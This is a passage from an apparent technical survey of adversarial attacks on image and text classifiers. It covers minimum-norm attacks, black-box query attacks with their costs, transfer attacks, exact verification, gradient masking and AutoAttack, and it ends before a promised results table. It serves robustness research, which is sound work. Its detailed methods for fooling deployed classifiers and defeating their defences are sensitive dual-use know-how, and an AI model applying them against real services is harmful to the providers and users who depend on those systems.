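The optimiser, L-BFGS, uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves, and one version handles upper and lower limits on each feature. The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises the size of the perturbation. If c is too high, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, and if c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Finding a suitable c therefore meant solving the problem repeatedly with different values. This procedure is exact for a convex loss but only approximate for a neural network.

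Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced cross-entropy with a penalty based on the margin. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the problem becomes

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·max(margin, 0) over δ, with x + δ in the valid range.

Here c multiplies the penalty instead of the distance. The penalty is zero once the model is wrong, so it doesn't push the input further past the boundary. An attacker who wants a confident mistake can replace the 0 with −κ, so that the penalty keeps falling until the wrong class leads by κ.

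In the linear example, c = 0.2 gives δ = (−0.2, 0.1, −0.05) and a margin of 0.475, so the attack fails. At c = 0.381 the margin reaches zero and the perturbation's length equals the ℓ2 radius, 0.436. Any larger c gives the same perturbation. With a network, however, a large c makes the first steps reduce the penalty as quickly as possible, regardless of distance, and the search can end at a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that succeeds is usually a good choice, and they used binary search to look for it.

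The best value of c differs greatly between inputs. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on handwritten digits and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Searching such a wide range takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible penalties, they allowed 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image.

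That comparison covered seven penalties. On digits with randomly chosen target labels, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the score margin. The probability margin did much worse, producing an adversarial example for only 44% to 74% of the images, depending on how the attack enforced the valid range, although the same quantity works well in fixed-budget attacks on defended models. Carlini and Wagner attribute this failure to the shape of penalties built on probabilities, which can be almost flat at the original image and steep near the boundary, so that a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. For one such penalty, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example.

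To keep the input in its valid range, they changed the variable:

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2.

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image and the optimiser can search over w without limits. This avoids clipping after each step, which might interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. In practice the interference hardly mattered, and clipping gave an average perturbation of 3.41.

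The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm involves only the largest change, so shrinking that one lets another grow, and the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% whenever all changes were below it. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack, froze the pixel whose change contributed least to the result, and repeated until the attack failed.

They built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image despite the defence. Against an undefended ImageNet model, the ℓ∞ version could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Rounding to whole colour values can undo changes that small, so they rounded the result and, if the attack no longer worked, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time.

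### Replacing the boundary with a plane

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point it replaces each class score with its linear approximation, finds the nearest wrong class and moves to the point where the approximate margin is zero. If the model is still right, it computes new gradients there and repeats. Under ℓ2, with two classes, each step is

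−(margin / ‖∇margin‖₂²)·∇margin.

The search often converges to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool finally enlarges the whole perturbation by 2%.

On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 7 seconds for L-BFGS. Its average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 3.9% for L-BFGS and 13% for the fast gradient sign method. But DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, and the sum of its steps is not necessarily the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

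When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest one. Suppose a model with two features has the margin 1 − δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₂². DeepFool's first step goes to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.25 and the gradient is (−1, 0). The second step therefore goes to (0.75, 0.5), which lies on the boundary at a distance of 0.901 from the origin. The nearest boundary point is about (0.79, 0.31), at a distance of 0.845. Carlini and Wagner found larger gaps on real networks. On their CIFAR-10 model, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.85 with DeepFool and 0.17 with their own attack, and on an ImageNet model it was 0.91 and 0.32.

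The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) keeps the linear approximation but pulls the search back towards the original input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give these steps:

1. **Plane.** Linearise the boundary with each wrong class at the current point and choose the nearest one.
2. **Two projections.** Find the point of that plane nearest to the current input, and the point nearest to the original input x.
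3. **Blend.** Move to a weighted average of the two, slightly past the plane. The second point gets more weight when the current input is far from the plane, up to a fixed cap, because a linear approximation made far from the boundary is less reliable.
4. **Backward step.** If the model is now wrong, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then move 10% of the way back towards x.
5. **Final search.** After the last iteration, look for a closer boundary point on the line between x and the best adversarial example.

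In the curved example, the plane at (0.5, 0.5) is the line δ₁ = 0.75. The current point projects to (0.75, 0.5) and x projects to (0.75, 0). With 10% of the weight on the second projection, and ignoring the small overshoot, FAB moves to (0.75, 0.45). That point is only 0.875 from x and almost on the boundary, with a margin of 0.0025. Later steps move back along the perturbation and forward along the gradient, which gradually aligns the two. They are exactly aligned at the nearest boundary point under ℓ2, but other points can also meet this condition, so FAB also restarts from random points around x.

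FAB also accounts for the valid range when it projects, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. If the first feature in the linear example could fall by only 0.3, clipping the ℓ2 solution would give (−0.3, 0.190, −0.095) and leave a margin of 0.162. The exact projection compensates by changing the other features more, giving (−0.3, 0.32, −0.16), with a margin of zero and a distance of 0.467. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, this projection takes about as long as sorting the features.

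FAB needs no step size. It is also unaffected by the rescaling that makes PGD with cross-entropy fail, because multiplying all the model's scores by a constant scales the margin and its gradient by the same factor. However, choosing the nearest plane requires the gradient of every class score, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Adjusting the radius during the search

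A fixed-budget attack has an easy constraint, and Rony and colleagues found a way to keep it while still looking for the smallest perturbation. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) uses the gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation and a simple rule to choose its ℓ2 length. It starts with δ = 0 and a length ε of 1. Each iteration does the following:

1. Add to δ a step of fixed length along the gradient of cross-entropy.
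2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current input already fools the model, and by 1 + γ if it does not.
3. Rescale δ to length ε exactly, then clip the input to the valid range.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation it found that changes the model's prediction. It always rescales the perturbation to length ε, so it can lengthen or shorten it, whereas PGD's projection can only shorten it.

In the linear example, the first step already has the best direction, so only the length ε changes. With γ = 0.05, ε is 1.05 after the first iteration and then shrinks by 5% each time until it reaches 0.439. The next length, 0.417, is too short, so ε rises to 0.438, which succeeds. A fall followed by a rise multiplies ε by 1 − γ², a reduction of 0.25%, so the successful lengths slowly approach the radius of 0.436.

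This removes the search over c. Rony and colleagues used about a hundredth as many iterations as the Carlini–Wagner attack and found smaller perturbations. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took them less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours for Carlini–Wagner.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN, 2021) extends the idea to other norms. It treats ε as an upper limit, so δ may be shorter, and uses the score margin instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the linear formula. After that, it shrinks or enlarges ε as DDN does. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, so the corrections start large and become finer.

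FMN's results still depend on its settings. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) made the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable and tuned them for each model. They fitted a statistical model to the results of trial runs, used it to choose the next settings to try, and kept the settings that gave the smallest median perturbation. On 12 defended models, the tuned attack found smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with, but every new model needs its own tuning runs.

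### Adjusting the penalty instead

Two later attacks keep the penalty but update its weight during a single run. PDPGD, a primal-dual method, alternates between lowering the penalised objective over δ and adjusting the weight, which rises while the model is right and falls once the model is wrong. In the linear example, with squared ℓ2 distance, the weight that balances the two terms is the 0.381 found above. For norms with corners, PDPGD handles the distance in a separate proximal step. Under ℓ1, this step moves each component of δ towards zero by the same amount and sets any component smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

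ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second penalty that grows faster than the constraint violation. If the violation stops shrinking, ALMA strengthens this penalty. The extra curvature makes the search more stable. ALMA works with any distance that has a usable gradient.

The ℓ0 count has no usable gradient. Changing a feature from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the count the same, and the count jumps only when a change becomes zero or stops being zero. The attack σ-zero replaces the count with the smooth sum

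Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ).

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09 and no change as 0. Gradient steps can therefore push small changes towards zero, but they rarely make them exactly zero, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises this threshold while the input fools the model and lowers it otherwise.

### A solver that needs no projection formula

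PGD, FAB and FMN all rely on projections that are easy to compute only for certain norms. Liang and colleagues instead used PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that needs only the value and gradient of each constraint function. At every iteration it approximates the constraints linearly and estimates the objective's curvature from earlier gradients. It then chooses a direction that improves the objective and reduces any constraint violation, and a line search sets the step size. If the violation is not falling fast enough, the solver gives the objective less weight.

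The distance only has to be differentiable almost everywhere, so it may have corners. It can be ℓ1.5 or ℓ8, which the usual attacks do not handle, or a perceptual distance.

PyGRANSO was slow when applied directly because each feature's valid range adds constraints, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. Liang and colleagues therefore "folded" each group of constraints into one. They counted each satisfied constraint as zero and required the ℓ2 norm of the remaining violations to be zero. If only two features exceed their limits, by 0.03 and 0.04, the folded violation is 0.05. For ℓ∞, they minimised a new variable t subject to |δ_i| ≤ t for every feature and folded those limits too. This avoids using the gradient of the ℓ∞ norm, which involves only the largest change.

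PyGRANSO also reports two measures of its answer's quality. Constraint violation measures how far the answer is from satisfying the constraints. Stationarity estimates how close it is to a point that no small permitted step can improve. The solver stops when both are below a tolerance, which Liang and colleagues set at 0.01. If it reaches the iteration limit first, the two values help the user decide whether to continue. FAB doesn't provide this guidance, and on many images it found its best perturbation only after the 100 iterations that AutoAttack allows by default. Even when PyGRANSO meets the tolerance, its answer may be a poor local minimum or slightly break a constraint.

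Liang and colleagues compared mean radii on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from 100 ImageNet classes, using defended models. Lower values are better.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, FAB | CIFAR-10, PyGRANSO | ImageNet, FAB | ImageNet, PyGRANSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | 435.4 | 408.1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 6.75 | 6.71 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

The improvement is clear only for ℓ1. PyGRANSO was faster than FAB on average, except for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. It can also solve the fixed-budget problem, but it took about ten times as long as APGD. It did badly with cross-entropy under ℓ∞, leaving a robust accuracy of 88.71%, compared with 69.44% for APGD. With the score margin, the two robust accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other.

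Liang and colleagues had no established attack to compare with for ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, so they checked the solver against itself on 60 images. They first ran a fixed-budget attack at 0.8 times each radius they had found. Every attack should have failed if the radii were right, but one succeeded under ℓ1.5 and four under ℓ8, so those radii were at least 25% too large. At 1.2 times the radius, every attack should have succeeded, but 13% failed under ℓ1.5 and 1% under ℓ8. The solver had already found adversarial examples within those limits, so these failures came from the fixed-budget search.

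### When the radius tells more than robust accuracy

Which of two models has the higher robust accuracy can depend on the budget. Suppose model A has radii of 0.02, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.10 on four images, and model B has a radius of 0.04 on all four. At ε = 0.03, robust accuracy is 50% for A and 100% for B. At ε = 0.05, it is still 50% for A but 0% for B. One run of a minimum-norm attack estimates all the radii, which show how the ranking changes with the budget.

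Radii are therefore most useful when there is no firm reason to choose a particular budget. They also identify the inputs nearest to a mistake and show whether a customary budget suits the model. The usual ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but the median ℓ1 radius that PyGRANSO found was 7.29. More than half of those images have adversarial examples well inside the limit, and robust accuracy at that budget is the same whether an image's radius is 2 or 11.

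Averaging the radii discards much of this information. If inputs the model already misclassifies count as zero, the mean radius equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so models with quite different curves can have the same mean. Cinà and colleagues object similarly to the median, which does not show whether an attack keeps failing on some inputs at large budgets, so they use the whole curve to rank attacks.

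A fixed-budget attack is still the better choice when the threat model sets ε and the goal is only to test whether the model withstands perturbations within that limit. The attack can use all its steps to cross the boundary, without also minimising the distance to x. It also suits the attacker described by Biggio and colleagues, who wants the model to make a confident mistake.

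## Searching without the model's gradient

PGD, FAB and the other attacks described so far need white-box access to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker may see a score for every class, only the predicted label, or nothing. When the attacker can query the model, the main constraint is the number of queries, because providers charge for them and may block an account that sends thousands of nearly identical images.

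### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure each entry of the gradient by moving one feature slightly up and slightly down:

g_i ≈ [F(x + h·e_i) − F(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

Here F is any loss that the attacker can compute from the scores, h is a small number, and e_i is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. In the linear example, with the margin as F and h = 0.1, raising the first feature by h gives a margin of 1.2 and lowering it by h gives 0.8. The estimate is (1.2 − 0.8)/0.2 = 2, which is the exact weight. Six queries recover the whole gradient. For a curved function, the error is of order h².

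Estimating one gradient over d features takes 2d queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) applied this estimate to the Carlini–Wagner attack. They calculated that a single gradient for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 input values, would require 536,406 queries, and an attack can take hundreds of steps. They therefore estimated 128 randomly chosen entries of the gradient at a time and updated only the corresponding features. On large images they also searched over a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values, which they enlarged to the size of the image. For difficult images they increased its resolution in stages and sampled entries most often where the perturbation had already grown.

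On CIFAR-10, ZOO made an undefended network misclassify every image. Its average ℓ2 perturbation was 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the Carlini–Wagner attack with true gradients. On Inception-v3, it succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 updates, or 384,000 queries, and its perturbations were about three times as large as those of the white-box attack. Making the network classify a bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries.

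Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer. They used natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all features at once along n random directions u_j with Gaussian entries:

g ≈ (1/2nσ) Σ_j [F(x + σu_j) − F(x − σu_j)] u_j

The difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is the rate at which F rises along u_j. Multiplying this rate by u_j gives a vector along u_j. If we use the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) in the linear example instead of random ones, the margin rises at a rate of 1 along the first and 3 along the second. The estimate is the average of (1, 1, 0) and (3, −3, 0), which is (2, −1, 0). This recovers two of the three weights with four queries. The third is missing because neither direction changes that feature.

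NES uses 2n queries per gradient estimate regardless of the number of features d, but the estimate becomes less accurate as d grows. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 1/√(1 + (d + 1)/n). With 50 directions, this is 0.13 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.014 for an Inception-v3 image. An accurate estimate would need roughly as many random directions as there are features, so NES saves queries only because PGD can make progress with very rough gradients.

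Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, about 13/255, and a randomly chosen target label for each image.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the two harder settings, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually shrinks the permitted distance from the original image while keeping the target label on top. When the model returns only labels, the attack replaces the missing probability with the share of noisy copies of the image that keep the target label, and estimating that share takes many queries. One commercial service charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would cost about $28 with all probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

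### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without a gradient estimate. Their attack makes a random change, keeps it if the margin falls and otherwise discards it. Under ℓ∞, it works as follows:

1. **Stripes.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, change each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. **Position.** Choose a square at a random place in the image. It covers 5% of the pixels at first and shrinks on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image, its side goes from 50 pixels to 3 over 10,000 queries.
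3. **Colour.** For each colour channel, pick +ε or −ε at random. Set every pixel in the square to its original value plus that amount, clipped to the valid range.
4. **Test.** Query the model and keep the new square only if the margin is lower. Stop if the prediction is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2.

Every candidate has each pixel value at one end of its permitted interval, which puts it at a corner of the ℓ∞ box. A linear loss is highest at a corner, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful perturbations of neural networks usually lie at corners too. Searching only corners also avoids queries on perturbations smaller than the limit allows.

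The squares suit the way convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under each one. Altered pixels can shift this sum most when they fill the filter's whole window. A group of 36 pixels fills 16 windows of size 3 × 3 when arranged as a 6 × 6 square, 14 as a 4 × 9 rectangle, and none as a 2 × 18 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square, or the closest possible shape to one, fills the most windows for a given number of pixels.

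Squares also did best in experiments against an undefended ResNet-50 with a limit of 0.05, where the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Giving each value in a square its own random sign, instead of using one sign per colour channel, raised the average for squares to 153.

With the same limit and at most 10,000 queries per image, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images for Inception-v3 and on none for ResNet-50 or VGG-16, an older convolutional network. It averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries respectively. The median on VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes were usually enough. NES's median of 11,550 queries is not directly comparable, because NES had to produce a chosen label, while Square Attack could cause any mistake.

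Under ℓ2, the limit applies to all pixels together, so Square Attack erases the perturbation in one window to allow a larger change in another. With a limit of 5 on ResNet-50, it failed on 0.7% of images and took 616 queries on average. Gradient masking does not affect Square Attack, so AutoAttack includes it alongside its gradient attacks.

Tabular data has no equivalent of a square of pixels, since neighbouring columns need not be related. Keeping only the random changes that help still works, and it suits decision trees better than ZOO's gradient estimate does. A tree's score is flat between thresholds, so ZOO's finite difference, with h = 0.0001, would nearly always be zero, whereas a larger random change can cross a threshold.

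### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the model returns only a label, the attacker learns from each query only whether the input fools it. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that already fools the model and works back towards the original. The starting input is random noise that the model puts in a wrong class or, if the attacker wants a particular label, a picture of that class.

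In each iteration, the attack takes a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged. If the model is still wrong, the attack takes a small step towards the original and keeps it if the model remains wrong. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of all short sideways steps stay on the adversarial side. The attack therefore shortens these steps when far fewer than half succeed and lengthens them when about half or more do. It adjusts the size of the step towards the original in a similar way, and has converged when that size approaches zero.

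The Boundary Attack can find perturbations as small as those of gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, its median squared ℓ2 distance was about a third larger than DeepFool's and less than half that of the Carlini–Wagner attack with default settings. But it needs many queries, partly because a failed step provides so little information.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both successes and failures to estimate which way the boundary faces. Iteration t of their ℓ2 attack has three stages:

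1. **Binary search.** On the line between the original x and the current adversarial input, test the midpoint and keep the half that contains the boundary. Repeat until the interval is tiny, which takes about 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image at their precision.
2. **Normal.** From the resulting point, take very short steps along 100√t random unit vectors u_b. Let s_b be +1 if the step fools the model and −1 if it does not. With s̄ as the mean of the s_b, the average of (s_b − s̄)u_b estimates the normal, the direction that leads straight across the boundary into the adversarial region. Subtracting s̄ makes the estimate less noisy when the search has stopped slightly past the boundary and successes outnumber failures.
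3. **Jump.** Move along the estimated normal by the current distance from x divided by √t. Halve this step until the new point fools the model, then search towards x again.

If the first adversarial input in the linear example is δ = (−1, 0, 0), where the margin is −1, binary search moves it to (−0.5, 0, 0), at a distance of 0.5. With a perfect estimate of the normal, a jump of length 0.5 then leads to (−0.936, 0.218, −0.109). The next binary search ends at (−0.436, 0.102, −0.051), at a distance of 0.451. This round closes most of the gap between 0.5 and the ℓ2 radius of 0.436. On a neural network, the walk may instead end at a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

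The table shows the median ℓ2 perturbation on undefended ResNets when any wrong label counted. Lower values are better.

| Queries | CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | ImageNet, Boundary Attack | ImageNet, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, about 70% of the perturbations found by the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump were within 8/255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. Forcing the model to output a particular wrong label, chosen in advance, takes many more queries. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 perturbation for a chosen label was still 10.95.

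*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing directions without locating the boundary precisely. It looks for a distance at which only one of two directions fools the model, which shows that this direction reaches the boundary sooner. It outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker who cannot query the target can attack a substitute and hope that the adversarial example transfers, as it did for the PDF detector of Biggio and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings in their 2026 review. In the results below, the substitute was an undefended ResNet-50 and the ℓ∞ limit was 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. ViT and Swin are transformers, a different kind of network from the convolutional ResNet-50 and VGG-16. DiffPure is a defence that tries to clean the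 image with a generative model before classifying it.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
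| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

The extra steps make iterated FGSM stronger against the substitute but weaker against every other model in the table, because they exploit details specific to the substitute. Better transfer attacks are designed to avoid those details. Momentum adds up gradients from successive steps, so a direction that appears only briefly has less influence. MEF searches for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss, since a narrow peak in one model's loss may not exist in another's. OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and shifted versions of the image.

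The success rates count every misclassified image, including those the target gets wrong without an attack. This probably explains most of the adversarially trained model's 40%, which hardly changes across the first three rows. The review's averages also include the substitute. Leaving it out lowers the average from 91.2% to 90.4% for OPS and from 27.7% to 21.7% for iterated FGSM.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using those at nearby points, averaged 52.7%, while two later gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached only 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons were unfair. Some papers compared image-transforming attacks only against gradient-refining attacks, which are generally weaker. Others tested perturbed images in floating-point form, although a real attacker usually has to save the image to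 a file, which rounds the colour values. Many recent attacks also compute gradients on several copies of the image at every step, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report this extra computation and use the newer, more robust versions of standard networks.

Making the target give a chosen label is harder. With 300 steps on the ResNet-50, an attack that simply raised the chosen class's score succeeded on 22.8% of images for VGG-16 and 2.4% for ViT. L2T, which learns at each step which image transformations to combine, had the best average success rate. It reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model and 2.9% on DiffPure.

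These tests favour the attacker in one respect, since the substitute and its targets were all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker with less information, who started with 150 images and trained a substitute for a CIFAR-10 network by querying it. Carlini–Wagner perturbations computed on this substitute made the target misclassify 25.3% of images and produced the attacker's chosen label on 5.3%.

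### Exact search with integer programming

All these searches can miss an adversarial example. For some networks, a solver with access to all the weights can turn the network into a list of linear constraints, find the nearest adversarial example, and prove that none is nearer.

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums, which are already linear, with units that output z = max(0, a), where a is the unit's input. Suppose that a must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u for every permitted perturbation. A new variable t, which can only be 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

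z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a − l(1 − t), z ≤ ut.

If t = 1, the constraints force z to equal a, which requires a ≥ 0. If t = 0, they force z to be 0, which requires a ≤ 0. When the attacker adds these constraints to the minimum-norm problem under ℓ1 or ℓ∞, the result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The solver first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy and can only lower the minimum, so the resulting minimum is a lower bound on the robustness radius. The solver then sets one t to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, solves both, and continues splitting. The size of any adversarial perturbation it finds is an upper bound, and it discards branches whose lower bound is no lower than the smallest upper bound found so far. When the overall lower and upper bounds meet, the best perturbation found is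 optimal and its size is the robustness radius.

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of branches, so 50 such units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no t, so a network with many of these fixed units is easier to solve than one of the same size with few. Exact search still suits only small networks and, as Liang and colleagues note, only some distances.

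### Replacing words

Attacking a text classifier is an inherently discrete problem, because a word cannot change by a small amount. The attacker replaces words with others of similar meaning. If each of 20 words has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions of the text, including the original.

The simplest attacks rank the words by their influence on the prediction and replace the most important ones in turn. Wang and colleagues note that such greedy searches often end at a local optimum. For example, replacing either of two words alone might leave the score unchanged while replacing both would change the label, so a search that tests one word at a time would miss the pair. Some later attacks therefore keep many altered texts and improve them with a genetic algorithm or with particle swarm optimisation, which moves the texts towards the best ones found so far.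 Others take substitutes from a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, so that the replacements fit the sentence.

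## Telling a strong attack from a failed one

Every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the model is counted as robust on any image where the attack misses an existing adversarial example. A second attack can lower the bound but never raise it. If the model stays correct on images 1, 2 and 3 under one attack and on images 2, 3 and 4 under another, only images 2 and 3 count towards the combined bound.

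The same goes for the smallest perturbation found. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), a search built on a network verifier found smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack in 85.2% of cases, with a median reduction of 6% and a maximum of 14%. Gaps of that size rarely change a conclusion, but sometimes an attack fails so badly that a model with almost no robustness looks nearly invulnerable.

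### Gradient masking

The usual cause of a failed attack is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Very confident scores can cause masking by making the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as happened with defensive distillation. A processing step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression, can also cause it. Randomness in the model, or a very jagged loss, can do so by making the gradient point in a different direction at every step of the attack.

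An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence. If the defence transforms each image at random, the attacker averages the loss over many random transformations, a technique called expectation over transformation. If one component has no usable derivative, the attacker runs it as normal to compute the scores but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient. Such attacks have broken many published defences. In 2019, researchers issued guidelines for testing defences, but Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that later work found 13 defences published after the guidelines to be less robust than reported.

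### Six warning signs

Pintor and colleagues tried to make these checks more systematic. They listed six ways a gradient attack can fail, and gave a measurement to detect each failure and a remedy for it.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component, or bypass the component |
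| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average the loss over random changes |
| Faulty code | The last point does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
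| Attack ignores part of the defence | The perturbation fools the substitute but not the real model | Include every part of the defence in the loss |
| Search stuck in a poor region | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART) had faulty PGD code that returned the last point even if an earlier one had succeeded. An attack that fails with no limit on the perturbation is especially informative, because adversarial examples certainly exist in that case and the failure must come from the search.

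They then repeated the original tests of seven defences, applied the remedies and tested again, using 100 images per defence. The table gives robust accuracy and the results of two untuned APGD attacks. For JPEG compression, every attack except the repaired one used a substitute model without the defence.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
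| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial-example detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The attack on the diverse ensemble needed only more steps, because the original test had stopped PGD after 10. The k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, has a very jagged loss, so the repaired attack averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the image. It also took more steps and returned the best point it found. Two warning signs remained on some images, so the true figure may be even lower than 9%.

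Neither APGD loss was reliable on its own. Cross-entropy failed against distillation, while DLR did badly against both defences that reject suspicious inputs. One of these, deep neural rejection, gives unfamiliar inputs nearly equal scores, which makes the denominator of DLR almost zero. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can reveal known faults but cannot show that none remain.

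### AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduces the risk of such failures by combining attacks with different weaknesses. It runs four of them in a fixed order, and each one attacks only the images on which the earlier ones failed:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** raises the loss without favouring any particular wrong class.
2. **Targeted APGD** aims at each of the highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, using a targeted version of DLR.
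3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation and succeeds if it is within the limit.
4. **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients, is the safeguard against gradient masking.

With t as the target class, the targeted DLR loss is

(f_t − f_y) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores).

This formula needs at least four classes, so the standard version of AutoAttack cannot run unchanged on a two-class detector of malware or spam.

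*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each component adds by attacking four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Three of the models were adversarially trained, and the fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relied on masked gradients. The table shows the success rate after each stage.

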